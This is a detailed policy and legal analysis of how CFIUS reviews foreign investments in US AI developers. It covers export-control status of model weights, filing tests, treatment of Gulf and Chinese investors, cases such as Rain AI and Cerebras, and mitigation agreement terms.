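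But much of the criticism concerns remote access. A user who sends a prompt never sees the weights, and Commerce had advised companies since 2009 that using software over the internet was not an export. The case for controlling the weights themselves is stronger. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them "the actual technology item itself".

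Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could put models above certain technical thresholds into ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that do not yet have a permanent entry. Commerce controls items in that category for regional stability, so the models would become critical technologies again. Commerce might also control models through a rule called "Critical Technologies Controls", which the Bureau sent to the White House for review in June 2026, according to the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026). The rule concerns emerging and foundational technologies, but it is unclear from the public notice whether these include weights.

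### Other ways a developer can qualify

A frontier AI developer may be a TID US business even if its weights are not a critical technology. It could qualify through the personal data it holds, other technology it makes, or infrastructure it owns.

The regulations list kinds of sensitive personal data, including data about health, financial distress and precise location. In general, a business qualifies if it has held identifiable data of a listed kind on more than a million people in the past year. A business that tailors its products to national security agencies or their staff qualifies if it holds such data on any number of people. Genetic test results count in any quantity.

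Chat logs can fall under the list's health category, which covers data relating to a person's physical or mental condition and is not limited to medical records. The category for private messages does not apply to chatbots because it covers only services whose primary purpose is to let users communicate with each other. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, so a developer that has tens of millions of chatbot users and keeps their conversations almost certainly holds health data on more than a million of them. The argument is weaker for a developer that sells only to businesses and deletes their data quickly, and it fails for a research startup without users.

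**Encryption.** Much software that uses strong encryption is on the Commerce Control List for national security reasons, so a developer that writes such software makes a critical technology, even if it considers encryption a minor feature. But products sold to the general public can usually move to a mass-market entry that Commerce controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, so a standard chatbot app is probably not a critical technology. Specialized software that the developer writes for its own servers or for large customers is more likely to be one.

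A developer that designs its own advanced AI chips makes a critical technology. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was designing chips with Broadcom. Buying controlled chips from Nvidia does not count, because the business must produce, design, test, manufacture, fabricate or develop the technology. xAI is the clearest case because it is now part of SpaceX, whose rockets are defense articles and therefore critical technologies.

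It is harder to say whether models that can write cyberattacks are controlled. Commerce controls software "specially designed" to generate or deliver programs that break into computers, but a general-purpose model is not specially designed for that. The Harvard Law Review essay discusses Rozenshtein's suggestion that individual answers from a model might be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. It notes that the letter to Anthropic was aimed at the models themselves and did not mention individual answers.

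Most developers are least likely to qualify through infrastructure. The regulations list specific types of critical infrastructure, and an ordinary AI data center is not one of them. The list does include data centers at submarine cable landing stations and facilities that are part of the bulk power system, so a developer that owned a large power plant connected to the grid could qualify because of the plant.

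The large consumer developers are thus very likely TID US businesses with or without ECCN 4E091. Small laboratories are less certain to qualify. A team of twenty researchers with a promising training method, no users and only standard encryption may not, in which case CFIUS could review a foreign investment in it only if the investor gained control.

### Why access to weights may not count as access

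How a developer qualifies also affects which investor rights make a small stake reviewable. If weights are not a critical technology, neither the weights nor the methods used to train them count as "material nonpublic technical information", because that information must concern a critical technology or critical infrastructure.

A developer that is a TID US business only because of its users' health data could therefore sell our hypothetical fund a 2 percent stake and give it a complete copy of the weights. Under the wording of the regulations, the purchase would not be a covered investment if the fund got no board rights and no say in decisions.

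The weights also don't count if the developer qualifies through encryption or chips, because nobody needs a language model's weights to design either. A briefing on the encryption software that protects the weights can count, if the developer wrote that software and the briefing is detailed enough. Under ECCN 4E091, a briefing on the methods needed to produce the listed weights would have counted.

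Tying CFIUS to the export lists is reasonable if Commerce leaves technologies off the lists because it considers them harmless. It would then make little sense to screen a foreign fund's shareholding because the fund might learn about a technology that an American company may legally sell to it. The history of 4E091, the entry for model weights, does not support that assumption for weights. Morrison Foerster attribute the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule to protests by industry and allied governments about its impact, and Commerce dropped 4E091 along with most of the rule. In June 2026, between announcing the repeal and completing it, Commerce ruled that two models were too dangerous to export to anyone without a license.

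The gap affects only whether CFIUS has jurisdiction. Once it can review a deal for any reason, such as an observer seat, it can consider the risk to the weights and demand protection for them.

### Mandatory filing because of export controls

Most filings are voluntary, but the parties must file at least 30 days before closing in two situations. One depends on export controls and applies only to businesses that make critical technologies. The other depends on how much of the investor a foreign government owns.

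Until October 2020, the export-control filing obligation depended on the American business's industry code. The Treasury then made it depend on whether the business would need a US government authorization to export its critical technology to the investor. For dual-use items, that authorization is a Commerce Department license. The obligation applies even if the investor receives no technology. To determine whether an authorization would be needed, the parties treat the investor as the end user and consider its principal place of business or, for an individual, nationality.

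The parties then ask whether a license would be needed to export the technology to anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the votes in the investor. In the Treasury's example, a company from country F buys an American manufacturer, and exports of the manufacturer's technology to country F need no license. But a citizen of country G owns a quarter of the buyer, and exports to country G do need a license, so the parties must file. Separate owners' holdings count together toward the 25 percent if the owners act in concert or the same state controls them.

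One commenter asked the Treasury to raise the threshold to 50 percent. The Treasury refused because smaller holders could still have significant influence over the American business. It did adopt a narrower test for funds run by a general partner, counting only a 25 percent interest in the general partner. A foreign limited partner could therefore supply nearly all of a fund's money without its share of the fund triggering a mandatory filing.

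Export rules contain many exceptions that let companies ship controlled items without a license. For the filing test, the Treasury counts only three: one for certain technology and software, one for some exports to close allies, and one for encryption. The encryption exception matters most to software companies, because without it a foreign investor could have to file just because a startup had written a secure messaging feature.

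For many encryption products, the company can qualify for the exception by classifying the product itself. For more sensitive ones, it must send a classification request to the Bureau of Industry and Security and wait 30 days, so a startup that plans to close a funding round sooner may be too late to use the exception. The startup does not have to send the Bureau the twice-yearly reports that actual exporters owe. The exception must also be available for exports to the particular investor. Every critical technology that would need an authorization must qualify for one of the three exceptions, so filing is still mandatory if even one chip design does not qualify.

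### Mandatory filing because of a foreign government

Under the government test, filing is mandatory if an investor acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in a TID US business and a single foreign state holds at least 49 percent of the votes in the investor. The holdings of the state's national and regional governments are added together, but governments of the four excepted countries do not trigger the obligation. If a general partner runs the investor, the 49 percent threshold applies instead to the state's interest in the general partner. The test covers every kind of TID US business, including one that qualifies only because of personal data.

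The Treasury treats a parent's stake in its subsidiary as 100 percent when it calculates a government's indirect share. A government that owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of a fund therefore passes the 49 percent threshold, even though multiplying the two stakes gives only 36 percent.

The 25 percent threshold makes the test almost irrelevant to funding rounds at the largest developers. A 25 percent stake would cost about $241 billion in a company worth $965 billion, compared with $2.5 million in a startup worth $10 million.

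### The four stakes

The table applies both tests to our fund. It assumes that the government of a country not on the excepted list owns the whole fund, and that exporting advanced chip designs to that country requires a license. The columns show three developers that are TID US businesses for different reasons.

| What the fund buys | Only personal data | Only encryption that qualifies for the exception | Advanced chip designs |
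|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 2 percent, no other rights | Outside review | Outside review | Outside review |
| (b) 2 percent and an observer | Filing voluntary | Filing voluntary | Filing mandatory |
| (c) 2 percent and technical briefings | Outside review | Voluntary if the briefings cover how to make the encryption, otherwise outside review | Mandatory if the briefings cover how to make the chips, otherwise outside review |
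| (d) 26 percent and a director | Filing mandatory | Filing mandatory | Filing mandatory |

Suppose a developer's only critical technology was a closed model trained above the 10^26 threshold, and the fund bought 2 percent of the developer and an observer seat. If the parties signed on November 18, 2026, they had to file, at least on a literal reading of the rules, because the entry for weights was still on the list and the CFIUS test is whether a license "would be required", regardless of whether Commerce would enforce the requirement. If they signed two days later, the weights no longer counted as a critical technology, and CFIUS could review the purchase only if the developer was a TID US business for some other reason.

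The same reading would apply to earlier deals, because the repeal does not change what was on the list when foreign funds bought into AI developers in 2025 and early 2026. Whether any of those deals required a filing depends on the models, what else the developers made and the rights each fund received, most of which are private. CFIUS might also hesitate to penalize anyone over an entry that Commerce had told its own officials to ignore. Still, a careful lawyer would have had reason to recommend filing.

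### Penalties and unfiled deals

Anyone who fails to make a mandatory filing risks a civil penalty of up to $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount was $250,000 until December 2024. The maximum penalty would be $19 billion for a 2 percent stake worth that much, and $5 million for a $200,000 stake in a startup, which is 25 times the investment. CFIUS can impose much less.

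CFIUS also looks for deals that the parties had no duty to file, and can open a case if a member agency has reason to believe a deal is within CFIUS's jurisdiction and may raise security concerns. Its staff find these non-notified transactions through press reports, commercial databases, tips from the public and referrals from other agencies. In 2025 the Treasury set up an Office of Research and Analysis, whose scientists, engineers and data specialists investigate foreign investments.

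Few leads end in a filing, according to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025. Out of thousands of leads, the committee investigated 90, opened 62 inquiries and requested nine filings. It found in two cases that the parties had failed to make a mandatory filing. By comparison, parties submitted 347 declarations and notices that year.

The low numbers could mean either that most worrying deals reach CFIUS anyway or that CFIUS misses many of them. A sovereign fund's investment in Anthropic makes the news, so CFIUS can at least ask what rights came with it. A foreign investor's SAFE in a five-person startup may not appear in any database, and an observer seat granted in a side letter is even less visible. CFIUS may learn of such arrangements only after a later investor's lawyers read the startup's contracts and insist on a filing.

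## How CFIUS sorts investors, and the AI deals it has changed or undone

Once a deal is before CFIUS, much depends on who is investing. Suppose three foreign investors each offer to buy a 2 percent stake in our AI developer that comes with an observer seat. One is a Chinese province's investment fund, one is a Japanese insurance company, and one is the sovereign fund of a Gulf state that buys American weapons and works with Chinese technology companies. The developer's security is the same in each case, so if CFIUS treats the offers differently, it is mainly because of the threat part of its test.

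### What counts against an investor

In its annual report, CFIUS lists investor features that can raise concern, including control by a foreign government, a home country with a worrying record on weapons proliferation, business in sanctioned countries, and significant ties to third parties who might harm American security. CFIUS also considers whether an investor keeps buying into the same sensitive sector, which could apply to MGX because it has stakes in three rival AI developers.

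The Japanese insurer may have none of these features, but CFIUS still has to find out who owns it. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a German drug company's plan to buy another German company with U.S. operations. CFIUS flagged the deal because the buyer was a subsidiary of a Chinese investment firm.

The Gulf fund is the hardest of the three to classify. A government controls it, but that government is an American partner, and the usual fear is that technology will pass through the Gulf to China. G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, drew this suspicion because of its Chinese connections. Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman, said in 2024 that he was glad to see G42 reduce its investments in Chinese companies, according to NBC Miami. A Gulf investor can improve its standing by selling holdings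 and changing partners, while a Chinese state fund has no comparable way to reassure the committee.

### The 2025 policy

President Trump made this kind of sorting official policy in his *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* of February 21, 2025. Under the memorandum, restrictions on foreign investors in sensitive American businesses would ease "in proportion to their verifiable distance and independence" from the practices of foreign adversaries. The adversaries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan government of Nicolás Maduro.

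The Chinese fund ranks lowest. Trump told the agencies to use CFIUS and every other necessary legal instrument to restrict China-affiliated investment in technology and other strategic sectors, though he did not define "affiliated". He ordered a fast track for investors from "specified allied and partner sources", on condition that they avoid partnering with adversaries.

The memorandum gives Gulf funds reasons for both encouragement and caution. Trump welcomed money from allies and partners, "some of whom have tremendous sovereign wealth funds". He also wrote that China often invests through partner companies or funds in third countries. A law-firm commentary, Mondaq's *America First Investment Policy Sets Sights on China*, concludes that how intense a review is will seemingly depend on the investor's relationship with China as well as its nationality. On that reading, a French company with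 a large Chinese joint venture could face a tougher review than a Gulf fund that had sold its Chinese holdings.

The policy provides no scale for measuring distance and does not change the law. CFIUS must still assess each deal on its facts, and investors cannot sue for the easier treatment Trump promised.

Trump also promised to keep welcoming passive investment "from all foreign persons", which would include Chinese ones. His description of a passive stake is narrower than the one in the regulations because it excludes voting rights. Our fund's original purchase, a 2 percent stake with ordinary voting rights and no others, is outside CFIUS review, but it would not clearly count as passive under the memorandum.

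Trump also wants CFIUS to have more authority over "greenfield" investments, in which a foreign company sets up a new American business instead of buying an existing one. That change would probably need new legislation. A Chinese company that opens a laboratory in California and hires AI researchers away from American developers generally needs no CFIUS approval, because it has not invested in an existing business. Trump wants to restrict adversaries' access to American talent and operations in sensitive technologies as well, especially in AI.

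### The Known Investor Program

In May 2025, the Treasury announced the Known Investor Program in response to Trump's order for a fast track. An investor would answer a long questionnaire about itself before it had a deal to file. When it later filed one, CFIUS would already know much of what it needs for the threat part of the test. The program would not exempt anyone from review, and CFIUS says on its website that neither its jurisdiction nor the statutory process will change.

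The Treasury has been testing the idea on a small group of investors from different countries who file often, and keeps their names confidential. It asked for public comments in February 2026. In September, Fitzgerald reported in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026) that the launch should come in 2027.

The Treasury published its draft eligibility criteria in the Federal Register (2026). The main ones are these:

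- The investor has submitted at least three separate deals to CFIUS in the past three years, and at least one of them ended in clearance or in an inconclusive answer to a declaration. It expects to file another within a year.
- In the past five years, CFIUS has not notified it of a material misstatement or a material breach of a mitigation agreement.
- Neither the investor nor its parent has its headquarters in an adversary country or appears on any of six US lists of sanctioned, export-restricted or Chinese military companies.
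- No adversary government or listed company owns more than 10 percent of it or can appoint one of its directors. No other company or individual from an adversary country owns more than 25 percent.
- None of its directors or officers is a national of an adversary country or mainly located in one.
- To the best of its knowledge, it neither uses nor passes on to customers any components or equipment from companies on three of the six lists.

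Investors would apply these tests to themselves, and CFIUS would not advise them on whether they passed. Some of the tests are very strict. Read literally, one would disqualify an investor for having a single Huawei router in the office, because Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, is on one of the three lists. Having one vice president with a Chinese passport could also disqualify an investor.

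Yet the draft sets no limit on how much an investor may own in China, so a Gulf fund with billions of dollars in Chinese technology shares could still be eligible. The fund would have to describe those holdings in the questionnaire, along with its partners in adversary countries and its plans there for the next two years, and CFIUS would then decide how much weight to give these answers. This approach is hard to reconcile with Trump's condition that fast-track investors avoid partnering with adversaries, unless CFIUS enforces that condition when it reviews them.

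The three-filing requirement favors large, active investors. A fund making its first investment in an American AI company could not join, nor could one that usually buys passive stakes, because deals outside CFIUS review do not count toward the three.

The argument for the program is that CFIUS approves most deals anyway, and that if its staff spent less time relearning the ownership of familiar investors, they could spend more on difficult cases. According to the Federal Register notice, CFIUS approved more than 90 percent of the deals it reviewed over the past five years, about 70 percent of them in the first 30 or 45 days. CSIS notes that Japan and the UAE, which have promised some of the largest investments in the United States, were both among the five countries with the most filings in 2024.

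Some investors who commented doubted they would gain much. CFIUS already knows many of the answers for investors it has examined several times. It would still have to judge the vulnerability of each new American business, and it does not promise participants a deadline or a favorable outcome. Some commenters wanted lower filing fees in return for the extra disclosure, or a presumption that their future deals were less risky. Others wanted CFIUS to verify the answers more thoroughly.

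Swift and Soh (2026), in *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, object that the program helps only investors willing to be open about themselves. Both work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China. Their example is Canyon Bridge, an investment firm that set up in Silicon Valley in 2016, registered in Delaware and offered $1.3 billion for the chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor. Its money came from the Chinese government, but it planned at first to avoid CFIUS by presenting itself as American. It filed only after Lattice and its lawyers persuaded it to, and Trump blocked the purchase in 2017.

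Swift and Soh are right that a voluntary questionnaire would not have exposed Canyon Bridge. But a fast track could help indirectly if it freed staff to look for similar buyers. That will depend on how long CFIUS needs to read and check the questionnaires, which cover everything from governance documents to directors' biographies. The pilot should give the Treasury some idea of how long this takes, but the Treasury has not published any results.

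They also want CFIUS to exclude investors from countries that help adversaries evade sanctions and export controls, and name Turkey and Singapore as places where intermediaries have arranged sales of sanctioned oil. Excluding whole countries for this reason would be too crude, because an oil trader's conduct is weak evidence about other investors from the same country. The rule could exclude GIC and Temasek, two of the government funds that invested in Anthropic, because they are from Singapore.

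### What the 2025 figures show

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025 (207 notices and 140 declarations), of which 166 involved American companies with critical technologies. The table gives CFIUS's figures for selected investor home countries.

| Investor's home | Notices | Declarations | Filings involving critical-technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 33 | 5 | 8 |
| Japan | 23 | 18 | 20 |
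| UAE | 18 | 6 | 8 |
| Canada | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| Israel | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| France | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| Singapore | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| Saudi Arabia | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Qatar | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Chinese investors filed the most notices, 33, but when CFIUS counts each deal only once, Japan, the UAE and Canada lead and China falls out of the top three. Canadian investors filed 15 notices, so the Chinese notices cover at most about 15 separate deals. Chinese investors must therefore have withdrawn and refiled unusually often.

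Across all countries, parties withdrew 61 notices, 58 of them after an investigation had begun. In most of these cases, CFIUS had told the parties that the deal posed a national security risk, and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's conditions. A withdrawal therefore usually means that negotiations are continuing. The parties abandoned the deal in only ten of the 61 cases.

About a fifth of Chinese filings concerned critical technologies, compared with a third of Emirati filings and nearly half of all filings. This may be because Chinese investors avoid sensitive companies, expecting CFIUS to refuse, or because some buy into them without filing.

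CFIUS's annual report counts filings by the investor's country, but the committee doesn't publish clearances, conditions or abandoned deals that way, so outsiders can't calculate whether an Emirati fund has a better chance of approval than a Chinese one. A deal with buyers from two countries is counted under both. The report also has no category for AI, so a model developer might appear under software publishing, computer systems design or scientific research, together with companies that have nothing to do with AI.

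CFIUS counted one declaration and no notices from Qatar in 2025. It also counted one Qatari filing that involved a critical-technology company, which must be that same declaration. The Qatar Investment Authority invested in Anthropic in September of that year. If it filed that purchase in 2025 and CFIUS recorded it as Qatari, this was the filing. But the declaration could as easily have been about a different company, and the fund may not have needed to file for Anthropic.

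### The forced sale at Rain AI

The clearest known case of CFIUS removing a foreign investor from an AI company involved Rain AI, a small Californian startup developing energy-saving AI chips modeled on the brain. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was an early backer. In 2022 the startup, then called Rain Neuromorphics, announced a $25 million funding round led by Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco. Bloomberg News reported in November 2023, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that CFIUS had made Prosperity7 sell its shares. Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm, bought them.

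The funding round was announced publicly, but the account of CFIUS's role comes from anonymous sources, and the rights that came with the Saudi shares are not public. Lead investors commonly ask for a board or observer seat, and at a company with a critical technology, such a seat would have been enough to bring the stake under review.

If the report is accurate, CFIUS acted after the deal closed and would accept no remedy except a sale of the shares. The small size of the round did not protect Prosperity7. Unlike a presidential prohibition, a sale under pressure from the committee needs no public order, so there may be other similar cases.

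### Cerebras and G42

Much more has been disclosed about Cerebras, a Californian company that makes very large AI chips, because it had to describe its dealings with G42 when it applied in September 2024 to sell shares to the public. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, was providing more than 80 percent of Cerebras's revenue and had agreed to buy $335 million of its shares by April 15, 2025.

Cerebras and G42 voluntarily notified CFIUS of the sale of voting shares, according to the prospectus cited by NBC Miami. They later changed the agreement to give G42 non-voting shares and withdrew the notice. Cerebras maintained that the change made CFIUS clearance unnecessary, according to EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras*.

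SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems faces delays in IPO as CFIUS review remains unresolved* (2025) relayed a March 25, 2025 Reuters report in which five unnamed sources said Cerebras was still waiting for CFIUS to finish its review and for the new administration to fill key posts. On March 31, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, a statement that Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025) treated as official approval.

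CFIUS may have cleared the investment, or it may have decided that the revised purchase was outside its jurisdiction. The company's wording fits either outcome. The difference matters to the investor because only a clearance gives a safe harbor. Headlines about G42 being "cleared" do not settle the question, since the EnterpriseAM article under one of them reports that no clearance was needed.

Cerebras's reasoning also needs a qualification, because non-voting shares can still come under review if they carry other rights. The new terms did not reduce the leverage G42 had as the source of four-fifths of Cerebras's revenue.

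Cerebras withdrew its application for a stock-market listing in October 2025 and confidentially filed a new one on December 22, according to Renaissance Capital, which tracks such offerings. CFIUS can explain only part of that delay, because the company withdrew the first application six months after announcing that the issues were resolved. An unnamed person told Reuters that the new filing no longer listed G42 as an investor. Reuters could not learn why, so its reporting does not establish that CFIUS forced a sale.

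### The Saudi bidders for Anthropic's shares

In March 2024, while the bankrupt exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, CNBC cited unnamed sources in reporting that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. Anthropic's founders could object to prospective investors, but did not plan to object to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund. Bankruptcy court filings soon afterward showed that a company linked to Mubadala had agreed to buy about $500 million of the $884 million in shares that FTX was selling.

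There is no sign that CFIUS played a part. Anthropic applied its own test of investors, which was stricter than the law. CNBC described the shares as non-voting, so a Saudi fund's purchase would probably have fallen outside CFIUS review if it came with no special rights. Anthropic also distinguished between two Gulf governments that both had ties to Washington and Beijing. A developer can screen investors quickly and without giving reasons, but it can also change its mind when it needs money.

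Anthropic's position on the Gulf shifted. In July 2025 Wired published a message in which chief executive Dario Amodei told staff the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich authoritarian leaders, and that the hope of more money in later rounds could give such investors some soft power over the company. He planned to seek purely financial investments and refuse other demands. Such stakes would be close to the passive category that CFIUS cannot review, but they would not remove the dependence on future money that worried him.

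### Gulf stakes in the leading developers

No CFIUS case over a Gulf fund's stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI has become public. The companies and funds have announced the investments without saying whether they filed.

These investments are hard to reconcile with the Rain case. According to Bloomberg's sources, CFIUS would not let a Saudi fund keep a stake in a startup that had raised $25 million. A little over two years after that report, Saudi-owned Humain announced its $3 billion investment in xAI, and MGX co-led a funding round for Anthropic.

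The investors' rights could explain the difference. If Prosperity7 had a board seat and the later investors had only shares, CFIUS would have treated them differently under the same rules. Technology might also explain some of it, because advanced chip designs are firmly on the export-control lists, whereas Commerce did not enforce its control on model weights. But xAI is now part of SpaceX, so an observer seat there would be at least as sensitive as one at Rain.

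Politics also changed. The Rain sale took place under President Biden, whose administration openly worried about Gulf links to China. Trump has courted Gulf sovereign funds, and his policy lets a partner country's investors earn easier treatment. The timing fits a political explanation but is weak evidence for it, because Cerebras had already given up the idea of selling G42 voting shares when it announced the end of its case soon after Trump took office.

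Rain and Cerebras both designed chips, and the investors in question came from American partner countries. No one publicly accused either investor of stealing technology. In the Cerebras case, lawmakers and officials were concerned about what G42 might pass to China, and the parties responded by reducing G42's rights. Model weights do not appear in the public accounts of either case.

The cases are also a skewed sample. Outsiders know about Cerebras because it wanted to list its shares, about the buyers of FTX's stake because a bankruptcy court had to approve the sale, and about Rain because someone spoke to a reporter.

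## What a mitigation agreement requires of an AI company

According to Bloomberg's sources, CFIUS insisted on a sale in the Rain AI case. In other cases, it lets a risky investment go ahead under a mitigation agreement, in which the American company, the investor or both make binding promises to the US government to do or not do certain things, so that the deal no longer poses an unresolved national security risk. No such agreement with an American developer of AI models is publicly known, but CFIUS publishes the kinds of terms it uses, so it is possible to work out roughly what they would mean for such a company.

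### Agreements, letters, conditions and orders

Section 721(l) of the Defense Production Act, in title 50 of the U.S. Code, allows CFIUS, or an agency acting for it, to negotiate mitigation agreements with the parties to a deal, impose terms on them, and enforce the result. GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), a study of these agreements for Congress, cites Treasury officials as saying that CFIUS had no such explicit power before 2007 and relied on the government's general authority to sign contracts.

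CFIUS uses several overlapping names for its measures. In practice, the measures differ in who has to consent and how long the terms last.

| Instrument | Needs the company's consent? | Use |
|---|---|---|
| National security agreement | Yes | Lets a deal go ahead on negotiated terms, usually with no end date |
| Letter of assurance | Yes | Does the same with fewer or simpler commitments |
| Imposed condition | No | Sets terms on CFIUS's own authority, for example while the parties unwind an abandoned deal |
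| Interim order | No | Limits the risk from a completed deal until CFIUS or the President decides |
| Presidential order | No | Suspends or prohibits a deal, and can require a sale |

The law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) lists letters of assurance among the "lower-burden tools" that the Trump administration may use more often. Such a letter might suit a startup whose only sensitive product is encryption software.

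If our fund had already bought its 2 percent of the developer when CFIUS opened a case, the committee could issue an interim order keeping the fund's observer out of board meetings until it finished its review. If the purchase had not closed, CFIUS could suspend it for the same period. A company can challenge the committee's actions only in the federal appeals court in Washington, and the statute bars courts from reviewing a President's decision to block a deal.

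### What CFIUS may ask for

Every term must address a risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction". Suppose that before the fund invested, the developer already kept its weights on a server that any competent hacker could reach. CFIUS can require the developer to fix this weakness if the fund could exploit it with what its observer learns, but it cannot use a 2 percent investment to make the developer secure against every foreign intelligence service. The distinction is hard to draw in practice, because a fix that keeps out the fund also keeps out others. CFIUS cannot require the same fix from a developer with no foreign investor.

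CFIUS must also determine that the terms will resolve the risk. It considers whether they are likely to work, and whether the agencies can verify, monitor and enforce compliance. A promise by the fund not to repeat what its observer hears would be a weak term, because nobody can check what the observer tells colleagues at home. A requirement that the observer leave the room before technical items are discussed is easier to verify, because the minutes can record who was present.

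A mitigation agreement binds the parties to the deal and their successors. An AI developer often rents its computers from a cloud provider that is not a party to the deal, so the developer would have to write the necessary restrictions into its contract with the provider.

Since late 2024, CFIUS has been able to require the parties to respond substantively to proposed mitigation terms, and to each revised draft, within as few as three business days, according to Dechert. A startup that had never mapped where it keeps copies of its model weights would struggle to determine in that time whether it could comply with a storage rule.

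### The usual terms inside an AI developer

The CFIUS report for 2025 gives examples of the mitigation terms the committee used that year. None mentions AI, so the applications to AI developers below are illustrations.

Some terms prohibit or limit the sharing of trade secrets and technical information. An AI developer's list of protected information would start with the weights and the training code, but it should also include unpublished evaluation results. A report on which prompts get past a new model's safeguards may be only a few pages long, and someone could easily include it in the board papers.

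CFIUS can also restrict access to certain technology or systems to authorized people. The developer would then keep a list of everyone who can copy the model weights. The list would have to cover cloud accounts, because an administrator of the account that holds the weights may be able to copy them without being on the research team.

Separate computer networks make the most sense when the investor owns the developer and would otherwise share its email and file systems. A fund with a 2 percent stake normally has no connection to the developer's network. If the fund's government also owned a data-center company that ran the developer's models, separation would matter much more, and the developer might have to store its model weights on machines that the data-center company's staff could not administer.

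Location terms can require certain facilities and operations to stay in the United States. Applying such a term strictly to model weights would be expensive, because a developer that serves European customers from servers in Europe has copies of its weights there. It would have to move them back and serve those customers from the United States. CFIUS also uses a milder term that requires a company to notify the government before changing where it stores data, and to wait until the government confirms it has no objection. The agencies could then object to a site in the foreign investor's home country without closing the European one.

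Many agreements put someone in the company whose job is partly to serve the government. GAO examined 19 agreements, a sample too small to represent the rest, and found that 17 required the company to appoint people who met set criteria. One company had 14 days to nominate a security officer who lived in the United States, was an American citizen with no other nationality, and was eligible for a Secret clearance. CFIUS expects such officers to do what they reasonably believe American national security requires, and to meet the agencies without other company representatives when asked. At an AI developer, the officer would need to understand how model weights move from the training computers to the evaluation team and then to the servers that run the model for customers.

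An agreement may also require a security director on the board. If the investor has control, CFIUS can require an American proxy holder or trustee to represent the investor.

Eight of the 19 agreements required the company to pay for an outside auditor or monitor. An auditor checks compliance over a past period, while a monitor works with the company continuously. At our developer, the auditor could compare the list of people allowed to copy the weights with the logs of who had downloaded them.

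CFIUS can restrict communication between the company and the investor, and require notice and approval before foreign nationals visit. For example, the investor's board observer might receive the financial slides for a meeting but not the research update. A delegation from the investor could tour the offices once the security officer had approved the route.

A mitigation agreement can also require government approval for any later increase in the investor's holdings, including purchases that would not normally need a new review once CFIUS has cleared an earlier investment. If a developer raises money several times a year, the investor would need permission each time it wanted to buy enough shares to keep its percentage.

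Other terms protect the government's supplies. GAO found that almost half the agreements the Defense Department was monitoring at the end of 2022 addressed risks to those supplies. If an agency had built one of our developer's models into its software, the developer might have to keep that model available after its commercial customers had moved to a newer one.

### A draft for the fund with an observer

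The main terms for our fund, with its 2 percent stake and observer seat, might look like this. The wording and numbers are invented.

1. The developer will not give the fund any model weights, training code, unpublished training methods, security plans or unpublished evaluation results.
2. The agencies may reject the fund's choice of observer. The observer will receive edited board papers and leave the meeting when the board discusses protected information.
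3. The fund will contact the developer's technical staff only through the security officer, who will keep a record. Visits require ten days' notice and the officer's approval.
4. The developer will keep a list of everyone who can copy the weights. Nobody who works for the fund or its government may be on it.
5. The developer will give the agencies 30 days' notice before storing weights in another country, or in any data center in which the fund's government has an interest, and will not proceed if they object.
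6. The agencies must approve the security officer, who will report suspected breaches to them within two days.
7. An independent auditor will check the access list, the download logs and the record of contacts once a year.
8. The fund will not acquire more shares or rights without the agencies' approval.
9. The agreement will end when the fund gives up both its observer and its access to technical information.

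Many of these requirements exist because the fund has a board observer. The fund might still want the observer seat for the financial discussions alone, even if the observer has to leave whenever the board turns to protected information. But if it gave up the observer and took no other special rights, its purchase would be outside CFIUS review and no mitigation agreement would be needed.

The draft deals less well with leverage. The rule on further shares limits how much the developer can come to rely on the fund's money, but it cannot stop executives from trying to please an investor they hope will pay for the next data center.

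### How often CFIUS uses mitigation

CFIUS adopted mitigation measures for 25 of the 207 notices filed in 2025, or about 12 percent. It cleared 15 of these deals under agreements. The parties abandoned another seven, and the government wanted protection while they withdrew or afterward. In the remaining three cases, the measures were interim.

The number of deals cleared under mitigation agreements has fallen sharply since 2023. The figures below come from two law firms' reviews, Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) and Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report 2025 Key Takeaways* (2026). The reviews give different numbers of notices for 2023 (Dechert's is 239), but the rounded percentage is the same with both.

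| Year | Notices | Cleared under mitigation agreements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 286 | 41 | 14% |
| 2023 | 233 | 35 | 15% |
| 2024 | 209 | 16 | 8% |
| 2025 | 207 | 15 | 7% |

As Dechert points out, the big drop in mitigation agreements came in 2024, before President Trump took office, so his investment policy is unlikely to have caused it. In his February 2025 memorandum, Trump promised to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" agreements for investments from adversary countries. He also said that mitigation in general should consist of concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time.

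The share of notices cleared under mitigation agreements may not have fallen further in 2025. Parties withdrew and refiled a quarter of that year's notices, so many deals appear in the total more than once. Excluding notices that parties later refiled, CFIUS cleared 15 of 156 under agreements, or 9.6 percent. Clifford Chance's figure for refilings in 2024 gives almost exactly the same rate for that year, and about 18 percent for 2023. The cause of the 2024 drop is unclear.

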